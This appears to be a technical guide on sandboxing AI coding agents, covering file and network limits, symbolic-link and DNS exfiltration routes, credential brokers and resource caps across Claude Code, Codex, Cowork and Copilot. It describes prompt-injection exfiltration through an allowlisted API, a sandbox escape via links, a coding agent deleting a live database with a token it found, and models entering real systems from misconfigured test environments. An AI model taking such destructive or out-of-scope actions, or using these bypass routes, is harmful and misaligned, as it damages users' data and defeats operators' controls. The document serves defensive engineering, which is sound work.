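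| `~/reference/regions.csv` | Read | Allow, as a named exception |
| `~/reference/regions.csv` | Write | Ask each time |
| `~/Documents/payroll.xlsx` | Read or write | Ask each time |
| `~/.zshrc` (shell startup file) | Write | Refuse, even if the user would approve |
| `~/.ssh/` (keys for logging in to other computers) | Read or write | Refuse, even if the user would approve |

If these rules work well, the user sees no prompts during the task, so a request to open the payroll file would stand out.

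The tiers can conflict. NVIDIA's example of a named exception is a key in `~/.ssh`, a folder that many organisations would want on the list of forbidden files. A user's exception cannot override that list, so an organisation that wants to allow this one has to leave the key off it.

Claude Code can only approximate the top tier. An administrator can block files for every developer, and a developer's settings cannot remove the block. But Anthropic provides no setting that stops developers from exempting commands from the sandbox, and the sandbox's file rules don't apply to exempted commands.

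### Reads outside the workspace

Both products restrict reading much less than writing. By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read nearly the whole computer, including files that hold passwords. Anthropic supplies no list of password files to block, so users have to write their own. OpenAI's Codex, in its default mode, likewise confines edits to the workspace but lets commands read files elsewhere. To confine reads as well, users need a custom permission profile, a feature still in beta.

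NVIDIA advises against this openness because an agent that can read the whole disk can explore the machine for an attacker, and may find secrets and company documents unrelated to the task. In the spreadsheet example, the script could open the payroll file and print it. NVIDIA recommends allowing only the outside reads that the sandbox needs, ideally only during startup, and having the user approve any others.

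The argument for open reading is that programs depend on files all over the disk. A Python script needs Python itself and its libraries, which are usually outside the workspace, and git needs the user's name and preferences from the home directory. Blocking everything outside the workspace would stop both from working properly. OpenAI's sample profile for workspace-only reading therefore still allows access to a small set of system folders that common tools need.

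Claude Code has an optional setting with a similar purpose. Anthropic says it stops sandboxed commands from reading the home directory and other places where people keep files, but leaves system folders readable. Commands can still read git's preferences, but not its stored passwords. The setting also applies to the built-in file tools, even in the mode that skips approval prompts. A project's settings can turn the block on, but can't turn it off if the user has set it.

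Writing such rules by hand takes more work. In *Restricting Claude Code's sandbox configuration*, the software company makandra blocks the home directory to keep the agent from reading personal documents, then re-opens selected paths. Its sample settings also run git and a related tool outside the sandbox, where the read block does not apply.

Teaching slides from UT Austin suggest a compromise in which the agent can read anything except login keys and folders named "secrets". This needs little upkeep, but it protects only what someone has listed, so the agent could still read the payroll file.

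In the slides, the block is one of Claude Code's permission rules. Anthropic explains that such a rule covers the built-in file tools and simple commands that name the file, but not a Python script that opens it. If the sandbox is on, Claude Code adds the rule to the sandbox's list, which also covers scripts. A sandbox rule alone doesn't cover the built-in tools, so combining a permission rule with the sandbox gives better protection than either alone.

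The spreadsheet script needs only Python, the workspace and one reference file, so blocking other reads barely affects it. A coding agent that uses many tools will have more reads refused, but both companies now supply the exceptions that common tools need, which weakens the case for leaving the home directory readable.

### Mount modes

Under the four tiers, the script can still overwrite the original orders, because the spreadsheet is in the workspace. Preventing this takes a narrower permission. When Claude Cowork mounts a user's folder in its virtual machine, Anthropic offers three modes:

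- **Read-only:** the agent can open files but cannot change them.
- **Read-write:** the agent can also create, change and delete files.
- **Read-write without delete:** the agent can create and change files but cannot delete them.

The user could mount the folder with the original spreadsheet as read-only and give the agent a separate read-write folder for its results. The mode without deletion suits a task such as sorting documents, where the main risk is that the agent deletes too much. It protects the spreadsheet less, since a script can ruin a file by overwriting its contents. In companies, administrators can also restrict which folders users may mount.

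Codex's permissions for a path are read, write and deny. Write includes deleting and renaming, so no mode allows writing but forbids deletion. A denied file stays unreadable even inside a writable folder. When two rules overlap, the one with the more specific path applies, so a user can deny access to the whole documents folder and then allow it for one subfolder.

Claude Code's sandbox also follows the rule for the narrower path when its read rules overlap. In Claude Code's permission rules, however, a rule that blocks access always overrides one that allows it, however specific the allowing rule is. A user can therefore block the home directory and re-open the project folder inside it with sandbox rules, but doing the same with permission rules would lock the agent out of the project.

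### Symbolic links

A symbolic link is an entry in a folder that points to another file or folder, and a program that opens the link gets the target. Suppose `~/orders` contains a link named `towns.csv` that points to the payroll file. If the harness checks only the name, it allows the request because the link is in the workspace, and the operating system opens the payroll file. Anthropic therefore advises following the link before checking the path.

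Claude Code checks its permission rules against both the requested path and the target of any link. A rule that allows access applies only if both match, while a rule that blocks access applies if either does. When Claude Code can't work out where a path leads, for example because the links form a loop, its file tools refuse the request. A link can also change after the check, so when a tool opens the file, it confirms that the path still leads to the approved location.

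Links can also let requests bypass blocks. On macOS, the system folder `/etc` is a link to `/private/etc`. Before version 2.1.268, a block on a linked folder like this did not apply when a request used the folder's real path.

A more serious flaw arose because Claude Code's sandbox and its main process handled links separately. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-39861 Detail*, sandboxed commands could create links in the workspace that pointed outside it. The sandbox stopped these commands from writing outside the workspace, but the main process, which runs outside the sandbox, could follow such a link and write to its target without asking the user. The flaw affected versions before 2.1.64, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026) dates its notice to 21 April. Because neither part could have caused this alone, a team that enforces file rules in two places should test them together as well as separately.

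### Project settings that took effect before the user trusted the folder

When a user opens an unfamiliar project, Claude Code asks whether to trust the folder. In February 2026, two researchers at the security company Check Point published details of flaws that match the three described earlier, in which a project's settings took effect before the user had answered (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026, *Caught in the Hook*).

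One flaw was the hook that ran at startup. Another let a project's settings override the prompt that asks users to approve tool servers, so a server's startup command could run without consent. The third let a project redirect Claude Code's messages to a server controlled by an attacker. Those messages carried the user's API key, which gives access to an Anthropic account. Check Point warns that a stolen key could expose a whole team's work, because several keys can share access to files stored with Anthropic.

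ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution* rates the hook and tool-server flaws 8.7 out of 10 for severity and the key exposure 5.3. The public record for the tool-server flaw, GCVE (2025), listed no known exploitation when it appeared in October 2025. Version 1.0.111 of Claude Code had already fixed the flaw by then, and users with automatic updates received the fix.

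Check Point reports that Anthropic changed Claude Code to require consent before using a project's configuration and to send no messages to Anthropic's servers until the user has confirmed trust. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project or loading its settings as cautiously as a request from the internet.

Claude Code immediately applies rules in a project's settings that block actions, because they can only reduce access. Rules that allow actions or open extra folders take effect only after the user consents, and the trust prompt lists them for review. Codex, depending on its setup, may stay in read-only mode until the user trusts the folder.

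Claude Code never shows the trust prompt when it runs without an interactive user, as in an automated script, but it still uses some of the project's configuration. If the project is someone else's, Anthropic advises excluding its settings or turning off hooks for that run. Turning off hooks only in the user's own settings is not enough, because the project's settings take precedence and can turn them back on.

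## Limits on network access

Egress control limits which outside addresses a sandbox may contact and what requests it may send them. It can stop a script from sending private data out of the sandbox, downloading malware or giving an attacker remote control. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* lists missing egress control among four failures that its red team kept finding during six months of tests. Where operators had enforced tight limits, the testers could not connect to the sandbox directly. They had to work through the agent, which sometimes began refusing their requests, so their attacks were slower and less reliable. They still got some secrets by persuading the agent to reveal them in the chat, which network rules do not cover.

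### Why network limits need file limits

Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs to limit both network and filesystem access. If the network is open, a manipulated agent can send out any file it can read, such as the user's login keys. If the filesystem is open, the agent can tamper with software that still has network access.

Claude Code lets users turn off file isolation and keep network isolation if they only want to control where commands connect. An administrator can lock the list of allowed domains, but Anthropic warns that this reduces the risk of tampering but does not eliminate it, because the lock applies only to sandboxed commands.

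Programs outside the sandbox can undo a network limit even if no files are changed. On macOS, a Claude Code setting lets sandboxed commands connect to any service on the same computer, which developers may need to test a website they are building. Some of these services, such as debuggers, may accept requests without a password and could then act outside the sandbox on the command's behalf. The setting has no effect on Linux, where a sandboxed command can directly reach only the local servers it started itself.

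### One request, from the script to the internet

Suppose the script in the spreadsheet task has to download a list of regions from the statistics office, and it runs in Claude Code's sandbox. The request goes through six stages:

1. The script has no direct route out. On Linux, its network namespace has no connection to the user's network. On macOS, Seatbelt by default blocks every connection except the one to Claude Code's proxy, a program that forwards requests.
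2. Claude Code has set environment variables that tell programs to use the proxy. On Linux, the request reaches it through a Unix domain socket, a channel between programs on the same computer.
3. The proxy runs outside the sandbox. It compares the site's hostname with the lists of allowed and denied domains. The allowed list starts empty.
4. If the site is on neither list, the command waits while the user decides.
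5. Once the site has passed, the proxy looks up its numerical address and refuses the connection if the name leads only to local addresses.
6. The proxy connects to the site and passes data in both directions. If it has refused the request, the command fails and Claude Code tells the model which host it blocked.

The check on local addresses protects services meant only for nearby programs. On many cloud servers, for example, programs can get information about the server from a local address, often including credentials. Before version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy connected to whatever address an allowed name led to, so the owner of an allowed domain could have pointed the domain at such a service. In Claude Code, an allowed name can still lead to a private address on an office network, because teams need to reach their internal sites. Codex blocks private addresses as well as local ones,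 unless the user makes an exception.

Some programs, including most database drivers, ignore the proxy settings and so cannot connect even to an allowed host. This is safe but inconvenient. Anthropic suggests running the affected script outside the sandbox, with the user approving each run. For operators who build their own containers, Anthropic also describes a transparent proxy. The system redirects outgoing connections to this proxy regardless of the program's settings.

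Containers and virtual machines can use the same basic design. An operator can start a container with no network and mount a socket that leads to a proxy on the host. A virtual machine can run without an external network connection, with only a channel to the host's proxy. In a cloud, the operator can put the containers in a private network whose firewall blocks all outgoing traffic except to the proxy.

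Approvals also differ in how long they last. In Claude Code, the user can allow a site for one session or permanently. Claude Code saves a permanent approval as a rule for its page fetcher, and the sandbox follows the same rules, so both can reach the site. In auto mode, Claude lists the hosts each command needs, and the classifier reviews them with the command. The permission ends when the command does, which is closer to NVIDIA's rule that each exception needs fresh approval.

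In the mode that skips permission prompts, sandboxed commands can reach any host that isn't explicitly denied, unless a separate setting restricts them to the allowlist. Without that setting, a user who turns off prompts because the sandbox seems to make them unnecessary also loses most of the limit on network access.

### What the proxy cannot see

Most web traffic is encrypted with TLS. Claude Code's proxy does not decrypt this traffic by default, so it allows or blocks each request based on the hostname the program supplies. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to exploit this to reach a host not on the allowed list.

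A stricter proxy decrypts each request, applies rules to its contents and encrypts it again before sending it on. The operator must install the proxy's certificate in the sandbox so that programs trust it, and managing certificates adds work. The proxy can also read every password in the traffic, so it needs strong protection.

Claude Code users can replace the built-in proxy with their own. Claude Code then no longer applies its domain lists, approval prompts and local-address check to traffic sent to the replacement. A team that adds its own proxy to inspect traffic more closely could therefore end up with weaker limits unless it rebuilds these checks.

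### Name lookups

Computers use the Domain Name System (DNS) to find the numerical address for a hostname. If nearby servers have not stored the answer, they pass the lookup on to a server that the domain's owner controls, so the owner can see the hostname. Code in a sandbox that blocks all direct connections but allows DNS lookups can therefore still send data out by putting it in the hostnames it looks up.

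ChatGPT's code sandbox had this gap, according to Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026). In a demonstration, a user uploaded laboratory results to a customised version of ChatGPT that acted as a personal doctor, and the patient's name and the model's medical assessment reached the researchers' server. ChatGPT never asked for approval, and when the user asked whether it had sent the data anywhere, it said no. The model did not detect the transfer because it operated on the assumption that the sandbox could not send data out. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem itself, and it finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026.

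Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a similar problem with AgentCore Code Interpreter, its sandbox for AI agents. AWS describes the product's "sandbox" mode as giving limited access to AWS services, such as file storage. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* reports that researchers got data out of this mode through DNS while the environment still showed network access as off. AWS considered the behaviour intended and changed its documentation. One outside specialist advised customers to move sensitive work to a mode that connects the sandbox to their own private network.

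That move alone would not have been enough. According to the technical blog haitmg.pl, AWS had tightened sandbox mode by 7 April 2026. But in the blog's test of the private-network mode on 26 April, data could still leave through DNS lookups unless the customer had added a DNS firewall.

One solution is to run the sandbox in a container without a network, so that DNS lookups inside it fail, and have a proxy outside look up only approved names. The other is to restrict which names the sandbox can look up. AWS's *Network architecture* describes a DNS firewall that either logs or blocks lookups for domains that aren't on an allowlist, depending on its mode. Logging first helps a team learn which names its software needs, but the sandbox can still look up any name until the team switches to blocking.

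The owner of a domain can also defeat a proxy's address check by changing the domain's address after the check, an attack called DNS rebinding. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says Codex blocks a hostname if the lookup fails or returns a non-public address. OpenAI calls this check "best-effort" because full protection would require the connection to use the exact address Codex checked. It advises anyone who expects hostile DNS to enforce egress limits at a lower layer too.

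### Published network policies

Coding agents use several kinds of network policy, and the stricter ones prevent more useful work.

| Policy | Example | Work it prevents |
| :- | :- | :- |
| No network | Codex on a user's computer, by default | Installing packages, downloading data and using online services |
| Network during setup only | Codex cloud, by default | Any download whose need becomes clear only after setup |
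| Allowlist | GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, by default | Anything that needs an unlisted site, including open-ended research |
| Allowlist, with approval for unfamiliar domains | OpenAI's own use of Codex | Little if someone answers promptly, but unattended tasks may stall |

A complete block suits the spreadsheet script, which only reads a file and adds up numbers. Coding is harder offline. Users can turn on network access in Codex's settings instead of approving each request, but this alone gives commands unrestricted access. To limit commands to chosen domains, users must also enable Codex's network proxy, which is off by default.

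According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, Codex cloud runs scripts to install the project's software before the agent takes over, and goes offline after setup. A hostile page that the agent reads later therefore cannot influence what was downloaded. Setup is still risky because packages can run code while they install. That code has full internet access and may be able to read the project's secrets, which Codex removes only after setup.

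If the agent needs another library halfway through a task, it cannot download it. Users can avoid this by allowing internet access after setup, either to all sites or to an allowlist. They can write the list themselves or start from OpenAI's "common dependencies", a list of 71 domains for finding and building software. It includes github.com, google.com and azure.com, which all host far more than software packages. OpenAI says that finding the right domains may take trial and error, which makes the ready-made list tempting even when a project needs only a few of its domains.

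Other products offer similar choices. Kiro's *Internet Access* describes three levels of access for Amazon's coding agent: the minimum connections it needs, common dependencies, or the open internet. Users can also write their own allowlist. Docker's *Policies* describes a "Balanced" policy, which permits AI providers, package managers, code hosts and container registries by default, and a "Locked Down" policy, which blocks every domain the user hasn't explicitly allowed. Docker also logs which hosts each sandbox contacts, so users can base their allowlist on what their work needs.

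GitHub turns on a firewall by default for Copilot's cloud agent. The firewall's recommended allowlist covers GitHub's own hosts, package and container registries, certificate authorities and sites for downloading web browsers. When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to its proposed code change or to a comment, listing the blocked address and the command that made the request. Reviewers can then see that something tried to reach an unexpected site, or that the list lacks a site the project needs.

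GitHub's firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its command tool, not tool servers or setup steps, and GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass it. A sandbox's egress rules also don't control traffic from remote tool servers, because those servers run outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* tells developers to set network rules according to where each tool connection starts. Some connections start in the developer's environment, where the developer's rules apply, and others start from OpenAI's service.

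Allowlist entries also work differently across products. In GitHub Copilot's firewall, an entry for `example.com` covers all its subdomains, such as `files.example.com`. In Codex, the same entry matches only `example.com`. A team that copies its list from Codex to Copilot could allow more sites than it meant to.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the policy for its own staff's use of Codex. Administrators allow the destinations they expect Codex to need and block some they don't want it to reach. Codex must get approval for unfamiliar destinations. The published sample settings allow Microsoft's login site and OpenAI's own domains, and block a popular site for sharing text. Web searches use OpenAI's stored index of web content instead of live pages. OpenAI also uses its logs to see how often the network limits block a request or prompt for approval, and adjusts the policy accordingly.

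Asking for approval of unfamiliar domains lets staff do work that nobody planned for, but the protection depends on the answers. Claude Code users approve nearly all the requests they see, and they can tell little from a hostname alone about what a command will send there. OpenAI's reviewing model reduces interruptions but can make mistakes. For unattended work, refusing unlisted domains is safer. Claude Code has a setting for this, but a task may then fail because one harmless download was blocked.

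### How files left Claude Cowork through an approved domain

Claude Cowork's virtual machine could contact only domains on an allowlist. One was `api.anthropic.com`, which software uses to access Anthropic's models and other services. Cowork cannot function without it. Anthropic learned from an outside report that an attacker could use this domain to steal a user's files.

The attack began with a malicious file in the folder the user had mounted. The file contained hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to Anthropic's file storage service using the attacker's key. The proxy allowed the request because its destination was on the allowlist. It did not check whose key the request carried, so the files went to the attacker's account.

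The virtual machine worked as intended, since Claude read only files in the folder that the user had shared. The model's own defences did not help either. Anthropic says there was nothing anomalous to detect, because the data left through a permitted path.

Anthropic added a proxy that intercepts requests to its API. Each Cowork session has its own token, and the proxy accepts only requests that carry that token, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. The proxy also blocks certain request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch content from elsewhere for the sandbox.

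Anthropic placed the new proxy inside the virtual machine because the machine can identify the session's token, while Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from one sent by any other customer's software. The drawback is that the proxy is closer to the code it restricts. NVIDIA recommends enforcing network limits with controls that the agent cannot access, and a proxy inside the machine meets that standard only if code there cannot tamper with it.

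Anthropic now describes each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because allowing a domain allows every function the sandbox can reach there. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. Cowork needed Anthropic's API to get the model's replies, but allowing the API also permitted file uploads to any Anthropic account. A code-hosting site raises the same problem because it accepts uploads, even though an agent may need only downloads. Docker similarly warns that allowing github.com allows everything on it, including anything users have posted.

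*NVIDIA NemoClaw Research Highlights AI Sandbox Exfiltration Risks* (Underhill, 2026) reports a second case, in which researchers at the security company Lasso got private data out of NemoClaw's sandbox through approved channels without violating its policy.

Operators can limit what each entry allows. GitHub's firewall can restrict access to one section of a site, such as a single project's packages. Codex cloud can permit only the request types meant for reading data, although a request can still carry data out in its web address. The web version of Claude Code sends git traffic through a proxy that checks, among other things, that the agent is uploading only to the branch the user chose. A proxy that checks only hostnames cannot enforce these rules, because they depend on other details of the request. The Cowork fix is similar but also checks the account, which matters most on sites where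 anyone can open an account.

Writing such rules for every site takes effort, so the simplest improvement is a shorter allowlist. For the spreadsheet task, the script can run without network access if the user supplies the list of regions as a file. Then only the page fetcher needs access to the statistics office's site, and it does not need access to the folder of orders.

### Testing the boundary

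Operators may believe that a sandbox is offline when it isn't. In its September 2026 assessment of four incidents, Anthropic says that a misconfiguration left cybersecurity test environments connected to the internet, although the prompts said the models had no access, and that the models entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked as intended.

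Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that neither the company nor the partner that built the environments knew about the open connection. Anthropic found the connection only when it reviewed old test records, and says that checking every internet path beforehand would have helped reveal it sooner.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The company's new rules for cybersecurity evaluations allow no internet access by default, except the connection to the model's API. Testers must verify this before every evaluation, because the settings may have changed since the last check. They must also monitor network activity during the test and stop any run that goes beyond its permitted scope.

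Users of coding agents can run simpler checks. Anthropic publishes short test commands for Claude Code's sandbox and tells users to have Claude run them. A command the user types directly usually runs outside the sandbox, so it wouldn't test the limits on Claude. Codex includes a command that runs any program under its sandbox, so users can see what the sandbox blocks.

A network test should include more than an ordinary web request. In the ChatGPT and AWS cases, direct connections failed as intended but name lookups still worked, so a test limited to attempting to load a web page would have passed. Catching the Cowork flaw would have required a request to an approved domain with a key from a different account.

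## Keeping credentials and other private data out of the sandbox

A secret that never enters a sandbox cannot leak from it. Limiting network access alone gives weaker protection, because NVIDIA's red team found that an agent that can read a secret may still reveal it in the chat. NVIDIA therefore recommends keeping secrets out of both the sandbox and the model's context.

Many tasks still need a credential, for example to download private code or call a paid service. A credential broker is a service outside the sandbox that holds secrets and, on the sandbox's behalf, either uses them or issues short-lived ones.

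### How secrets get in by default

A program normally passes its environment variables (named values such as a user name or an API key) to any program it starts. If a developer's terminal has keys in these variables, the agent's commands often receive them. Security specialists usually recommend storing secrets in environment variables to keep them off the disk. NVIDIA considers this reasonable when only the owner's code runs in a container, but an agent can run a command that prints every variable.

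Other secrets are in files. NVIDIA lists cloud credentials in `~/.aws`, tokens in `.env` files, and the SSH keys used to log in to other computers. Its testers also found tokens in git repositories and in the shell's command history. Command-line tools also save logins in predictable places.

Automated jobs have a similar weakness. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that everything in a GitHub Actions job normally shares one virtual machine and one level of trust. A manipulated agent could read other components' keys and publish them in a comment on GitHub, which the job has to reach.

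Secrets can also end up in project settings. When a user permanently approves a command, Claude Code saves the command's exact text, including any password or token, in a settings file in the project folder. Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* reports a scan of about 46,500 new or updated packages on npm, the public registry for JavaScript software. Of these, 428 included the settings file, and 33 of the files, in 30 packages, contained credentials. Some were npm publishing tokens, which could let a stranger release an altered version of a package.

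Developers can prevent this by excluding the `.claude` folder from what they publish. Anyone who has already published a credential should replace it, because withdrawing a package version does not delete existing copies.

### The phishing exercise of February 2026

In the phishing exercise described earlier, Claude Code sent an employee's AWS credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. All the runs used the same prompt, so the figure measures how reliably that prompt worked, not how often employees fall for such emails.

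The instruction came from the user, so the model's defences had little to detect. Anthropic adds that a human contractor with that script would have done the same. Only a limit on file or network access would have stopped the upload, and Claude Code's defaults don't guarantee either. Even with the sandbox on, commands can read the AWS folder by default, and an employee who trusted the instructions might have approved the request to an unfamiliar site.

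After the exercise, Anthropic staff shared the working prompt on Slack, the company's chat system, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The company then added a marker to the discussion so that it would notice if an agent picked up the text.

### Claude Code's git proxy

In the web version of Claude Code, each session runs by default in a virtual machine on Anthropic's servers. The agent has to download code from GitHub and upload its changes, which normally requires a GitHub token. Anthropic keeps the user's token outside the virtual machine and handles each request in five steps:

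1. The git program in the virtual machine has a limited credential, which Anthropic created for use with its proxy.
2. When the agent uploads a change, git sends the request and this credential to the proxy.
3. The proxy verifies the credential.
4. The proxy checks what the request would do. In the original design, this included checking the repository and the branch, which is a separate line of work within the repository.
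5. If the request passes, the proxy attaches the real token and forwards the request to GitHub.

Code in the virtual machine can read the limited credential but not the GitHub token. Anyone who stole the limited credential would still have to get requests past the proxy's checks.

The branch check has since changed. When Anthropic introduced the proxy in October 2025, it accepted uploads only to the session's configured branch, and Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* still described a similar limit in July 2026. By November, however, *Cloud environments* stated that the proxy does not limit which branches an upload can change. It rejects only branch deletions and uploads of anything other than a branch. Anthropic now tells users to restrict branches with GitHub's protection rules. If a team relied on the old check and has no such rule for its main branch, a manipulated agent may be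 able to change the code there.

The proxy limits GitHub API requests to repositories attached to the session. It also rejects every request to GitHub's GraphQL interface, so some common commands for managing issues and pull requests fail. Scripts that read the GitHub token get only a placeholder.

Users can supply their own token as an environment variable, which scripts can use directly. But every command in the session can read that token, and so can anyone else who uses the same environment.

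### Brokers for other services

In July 2026, Anthropic's cloud environments had no secrets store, and the company advised users not to add API keys. By November it had introduced "network secrets", which apply the git proxy's method to other services. The user stores a key and lists the hosts that may receive it. Anthropic adds the key to matching requests after they leave the virtual machine, so the key never appears in the session's files or variables.

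This works only for services that accept connections from the internet, and Anthropic never sends these keys to public package registries. Storing a key also lets the sandbox reach that key's hosts, even if the environment's network rules would otherwise block them. The key works in every session in that environment, whoever started it, until somebody deletes it, so a key added for one job can give later jobs more access.

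GitHub uses several brokers for its Agentic Workflows, which run coding agents inside GitHub Actions. One proxy holds the token for the model's provider, and a separate gateway holds the credentials for tool servers. The agent runs in its own container, which has neither the token nor the credentials. It needs the compilers and other programs on the virtual machine, so GitHub gives it read-only access to the machine's files and covers selected folders with empty ones. This avoids installing the programs twice, but the agent can read any secret in a folder that hasn't been covered.

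Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes adding a broker to a hosted agent service that began without one. In the first version, the agent's code ran in the same container as its credentials. A prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment, and an attacker who obtained the tokens stored there could start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic moved the harness out of the container and put the credentials for outside tools in a vault. When Claude calls one of these tools, a proxy uses a session token to find the right credentials and makes the call without revealing them, even to the harness.

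Managed Agents treats git differently. Anthropic uses the repository's token to download the code at startup, and connects the token to the local copy so that later uploads work. Anthropic says the agent never handles the token, but does not explain how it stops commands in the sandbox from reading it. Git can store such tokens in a project's settings, where a command could read them.

### Short-lived tokens

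Some programs cannot work through a proxy that adds the key for them. For these, a broker can issue a short-lived token that covers only one task. If the token enters the sandbox, code there can copy it, but anyone who steals it has little time to use it before it expires. NVIDIA advises starting the sandbox with few or no credentials and adding only what the task needs, ideally through a mechanism that the agent cannot access directly.

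A secrets manager stores keys in encrypted form, but OpenAI warns that a key is exposed to the agent's code once it is injected into the sandbox. In the setup OpenAI describes for developers, a proxy outside the sandbox adds the keys for other services, but one OpenAI key stays readable inside the sandbox. That key can only connect a sandbox to OpenAI's service, so an attacker would gain much less by stealing it than by stealing the developer's main key.

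Claude Cowork combines both ideas by keeping the user's credentials in the computer's keychain, its built-in password store, and giving the virtual machine a limited token for each session. Revoking that token does not affect the user's own credentials.

### Secrets available only during setup

Codex cloud removes secrets before the agent starts. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* explains that only setup scripts can use them, for example to install a private package. A hostile page that the agent reads later therefore cannot make it reveal them, but the agent also cannot use them to call a service while it works. Users have to enter a credential as a secret to get this protection, because ordinary environment variables remain available for the whole task.

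A setup script can undo this protection by writing the secret to a file. After setup, OpenAI caches the container for up to 12 hours. On Business and Enterprise plans, everyone with access to the environment shares that cache, so a saved secret could also reach a colleague's agent. Packages may also be able to read secrets while they install.

By contrast, the agent can use Anthropic's network secrets, but setup scripts cannot. A setup script that needs a password therefore has to contain it, and anyone who uses the environment can read the script.

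| Method | What code in the sandbox can read | What a manipulated agent can do |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Key in an environment variable | The key | Copy it, and use it until somebody revokes it |
| Short-lived token in the sandbox | The token | Use or copy it until it expires |
| Secret available only during setup | Nothing, unless setup saved the secret | Nothing with the secret, if setup did not save it |
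| Proxy that adds the key outside | At most a credential for the proxy | Make any request that the proxy permits |

### Misuse of permitted access

A broker hides a key from the agent but still lets the agent use it, so the key's permissions matter as much as where it is stored. A deletion at a company called PocketOS in April 2026 illustrates this.

SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds* reports that Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential mismatch in a test environment and then deleted a company's live database. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database. According to Railway, the agent had found a long-lived Railway token on the user's machine. Nobody had told it to delete a database, but it treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing another problem.

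The token gave access to everything in the account. Railway also offers tokens limited to one project or environment, but Abdelwahab acknowledges that the right choice was not obvious when creating a token. Users had 48 hours to undo a deletion made in Railway's dashboard, but its API deleted data immediately. SC Media reported that the backups were gone too, but Abdelwahab says that they only appeared unavailable and that Railway recovered all the data. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its API.

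Keeping the token off the disk would have stopped the agent from finding it. But if a broker had added the same token to the agent's requests, the deletion would still have succeeded. A token limited to the test environment would have protected the live database in either case.

Anthropic warns against relying on narrow permissions alone, because whoever sets them has to guess what an increasingly capable model cannot do with a limited token. This is a good reason to keep even limited tokens out of the agent's reach, but a broker's tokens still need to be narrow, since the agent can use whatever the broker allows.

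GitHub also restricts what an agent can do with its permissions. In Agentic Workflows, the agent can read from GitHub but can only queue its changes. After it exits, other software checks the queue. The workflow's author can permit only certain kinds of change and cap their number, for example at three proposed code changes per run. The checks can also remove web links and secrets from the text of the queued changes. The cap prevents an agent from flooding a project with comments, but a harmful code change that looks ordinary could still pass the checks.

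Revoking a credential limits how long it can be misused. NVIDIA recommends revoking a task's token as soon as the task ends. OpenAI advises replacing long-lived credentials regularly and revoking them immediately if anyone suspects they have been exposed. Operators need to know which keys a session could use, including those a broker added for it.

### Giving the agent less data

A broker cannot hide data that the agent has to read, so the alternative is to give the agent less of it. Anthropic notes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more broadly than one that can change live data. Read-only access would have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, but it does not keep data private, because the agent may still be able to read every customer's record.

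In the spreadsheet task, the agent needs only each order's region and amount to calculate the totals. The user could give it a copy without names, addresses or payment details, which would keep a hostile web page from obtaining them. The copy should keep the order numbers if the agent also has to look for duplicates, so what can be removed depends on the task.

Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web* explains that Claude Code sometimes uploads a local repository to a cloud session instead of downloading it from GitHub. On macOS and Linux, it leaves out uncommitted changes to files whose names suggest credentials or keys. On Windows, outside the Windows Subsystem for Linux, it uploads uncommitted changes to any file that git tracks. A full upload always includes the project's history on every branch. A password deleted from the project last year may still be in that history, so the safest course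 is to replace it.

### Separating users

OpenAI recommends separate environments for users or workloads that must not share data. NVIDIA's testers found several agents that held one person's credentials but were open to any authorised user of the company's internal network. A colleague could then act with that person's access, and the testers could often take the credentials and use them elsewhere. NVIDIA advises restricting each agent to named users and matching its permissions to those of the person using it.

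Shared agents make this harder. Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for Slack, works in channels under an identity that belongs to the whole organisation, and its sessions use environments that the organisation controls. Anthropic warns against putting secrets in a shared environment's variables, because every member's sessions can read them. A network secret hides the key, but all those sessions can still use it. A shared key should therefore allow only actions that every member is permitted to take.

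Anthropic has not settled whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit the user's permissions, and suggests the answer may be a mixture of the two. An agent with its own identity can have less access than the user, and an administrator can revoke that access separately. But if several people share the agent, it may give one of them access that only another should have. Inheriting permissions avoids this problem but gives the agent access that the task may not need.

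Separate environments also have to start clean, because a sandbox that passes from one user to another may still contain the first user's files.

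## Limits on CPU, memory, running time and lifetime

A sandboxed script with no secrets and no network access can still make a computer unusable by taking all its memory or filling its disk. Resource limits prevent this by capping a tool call's processor time, memory, disk space, running time and number of processes. A limit on the sandbox's lifetime keeps old files and passwords from building up inside it.

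### What the limits prevent

Both attacks and ordinary mistakes cause these problems. *AgentBay* (Piao, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes a sandbox service from Alibaba Cloud. It warns that model-written code may contain endless loops and resource leaks, in which a program keeps claiming memory or files without releasing them. It also warns that data-analysis scripts can run out of memory.

The spreadsheet script could go wrong in all these ways without any hostile text. A loop that never meets its end condition would keep a processor core busy until somebody stopped it. A faulty comparison that pairs every order with every other would turn 300,000 orders into 90 billion pairs, far more than memory could hold. A script that starts a new process for each row could reach the system's limit on processes, and one that writes a log message inside an endless loop would fill the disk.

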